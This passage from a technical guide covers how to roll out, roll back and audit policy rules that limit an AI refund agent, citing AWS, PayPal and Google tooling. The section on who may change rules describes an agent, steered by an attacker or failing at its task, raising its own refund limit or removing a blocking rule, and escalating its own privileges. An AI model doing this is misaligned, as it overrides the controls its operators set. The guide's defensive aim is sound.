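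Each engine polls a server for new bundles. In the documentation's sample settings, it waits 10 to 20 seconds between polls, so engines switch at slightly different times. Until they have all switched, a session whose calls go to different engines can be subject to both the old and the new limit. The server can shorten the delay with long polling, holding each engine's request open until an update is ready or a time limit passes.

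An engine can also miss a version. If the shop signs its bundles and an engine can't verify a new one, the engine keeps the old bundle, with the old limit, and reports the failure. An engine that restarts while the server is unreachable can load the last bundle it saved, which may be older than the edit. The shop should compare the revision each engine is running with the one it published.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal rolls out rule changes at a larger scale. PayPal's gateway handles millions of requests a day and uses Open Policy Agent to decide which models staff and applications may call and how much they may spend. New budgets start in shadow mode, and administrators can pilot a rule on a chosen group and schedule when it takes effect. If a policy bundle fails to load, the gateway keeps using the last good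 one.

If a spending rule raises an error in shadow mode, PayPal's gateway only logs it, but once the rule is in force, the same error causes the gateway to deny the request. A team should therefore fix the errors in its shadow log before it promotes the rule.

### Rolling back

In AgentCore, the quickest way to withdraw a rule is to move it from `ACTIVE` back to `LOG_ONLY`. AWS keeps the rule's ID and text. The shop stops refusing customers, but the rule still logs what it would have done, so the shop can investigate what went wrong.

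Demoting a change works cleanly only if the shop wrote it as a separate rule. If the shop lowered the limit by editing 500 to 200 in its only refund permit, demoting that permit makes the engine deny every refund by default. If it instead added a forbid on refunds over $200, demoting the forbid restores the $500 limit. The shop can likewise put a higher limit in a new permit. Once it is confident in the change, it can merge the rules and use formal analysis to confirm that the merged version is equivalent.

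Google's Agent Gateway has a less selective switch. In its tutorial, Google turns on enforcement by pointing the gateway's authorization policy to a second, enforcing extension, while the dry-run version stays available. An operator could point the policy back to the dry-run version, but that would turn off enforcement for every access rule behind the policy, not just the faulty one.

Restoring the previous version isn't always right either, because it may be only an hour old. AWS recommends designating a known-good version as the baseline, aiming to restore it in under five minutes, and rehearsing the procedure every quarter. A rollback doesn't reverse what the rule has already done. The shop still has to contact the customers it wrongly refused, or try to recover money it wrongly paid.

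Returning a forbid rule to shadow mode removes its protection, so some advice about rollback is risky when applied to safety rules. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that maintain computer systems, says that a rise in unsupported actions or a change in monitoring coverage should send a system back to shadow mode. That is cautious for an agent, because the agent loses the power to act. If the shop loses its logs during a rollout, it should hold the rule at its current stage, or stop the agent from paying refunds, before considering demoting the rule.

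### Emergency changes

Teams tend to skip the stages in an emergency, because a shop losing $20,000 a day to fraudsters can't wait five days for a canary. But Cloudflare's December 2025 outage began with a step taken during an urgent security response.

Even a very short stage helps. If the shop enforces its emergency limit on 10% of traffic for ten minutes, the limit applies to about 140 calls, which is enough to expose a rule that crashes the engine on every call. At the fraudsters' pace, the ten-minute delay costs about $140.

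The shop should also limit the emergency route to rules that the formal comparison marks as "less permissive", that name one tool, and that a second person has read. The syntax, schema and replay checks should still run. A full review should follow the next working day, because an emergency rule becomes permanent if nobody revisits it.

Sometimes an urgent change loosens a rule. If a manufacturer recalls a $900 espresso machine, the shop may want its agent to refund all of them that day. The permit should cover only that product, set a maximum total, and expire automatically. AWS similarly advises that an agent's credentials last 15 to 60 minutes and that any extra permission be revoked when the operation finishes.

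The end date of an emergency restriction should instead trigger a reminder, and a person should decide whether to remove it. If the restriction lapses automatically on Friday night while the fraud continues, the shop loses money all weekend.

### Who may change a rule

Every change should involve at least two people, one who writes the rule and another who approves it after reading the text, the analysis verdict and the shadow results. Either of them, or an automated system, can then promote the approved version, but none of them can edit it. The system can enforce this by storing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the rule changes.

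Different people can have authority over different rules. Sasidharan and colleagues report that platform administrators and business-unit administrators at PayPal have separate roles for writing rules, with approval steps. This fits the two-tier design that Redpanda tested, in which an agent's team can only narrow what the data's owner allows.

The governed agent must not be able to write, approve or promote its own rules. Otherwise, an attacker who can steer the agent could have it raise the refund limit and then request a larger refund. Even without an attacker, an agent that keeps failing at a task may try to remove the rule that blocks it. AWS warns that agents able to create or modify access policies can escalate their own privileges. It recommends a permission boundary, which caps the agent's permissions even if somebody changes its policies.

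The shop also has to block indirect ways for an agent to change the rules. AWS recommends an organization-wide rule that bars anything tagged as an agent from taking on a human operator's role. A coding agent with write access to the repository that stores the rules could also change them, even if nobody thinks of it as part of the refund system.

An agent can still suggest a change. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, the agent's requested operations go into a file, and a separate process with higher privileges validates them and carries them out. The refund agent could likewise propose a higher limit as text for a person to consider. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* adds that a version must not change itself during its canary, because the team would then be monitoring a version it had never checked.

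### What the audit record holds

If a customer asks in March why the agent refused her refund in November, the current rules won't help. The shop needs a record of the rules as they stood and of how they came to be in force:

| Part of the record | What it holds |
|---|---|
| The change | Old and new text with their hashes, the reason, and who wrote, approved and promoted it |
| The evidence | Test results, the analysis verdict, and the shadow log's matches and flips |
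| The rollout | Start and end of each stage, number of calls, measures and alerts |
| Any rollback | Who ordered it, why, and what the shop did for the customers affected |
| Each decision | The attributes, the result, any approval, and the versions of the rules, model, prompt and tools |

Much of the rollout part follows the list in *Evidence-Governed Adoption*. The last row draws on *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey that recommends recording every component's version with each trace. A deployment date can't replace these records, because two limits are in force at once during a staged rollout, and a refund may have failed because of a new model rather than the rule.

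The publishing system should write the record as part of each change, so that nobody can promote a rule without one. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the record. The record also contains customers' messages and order details, and the survey warns that logs like these can leak data unless the operator redacts them and controls who can read them.
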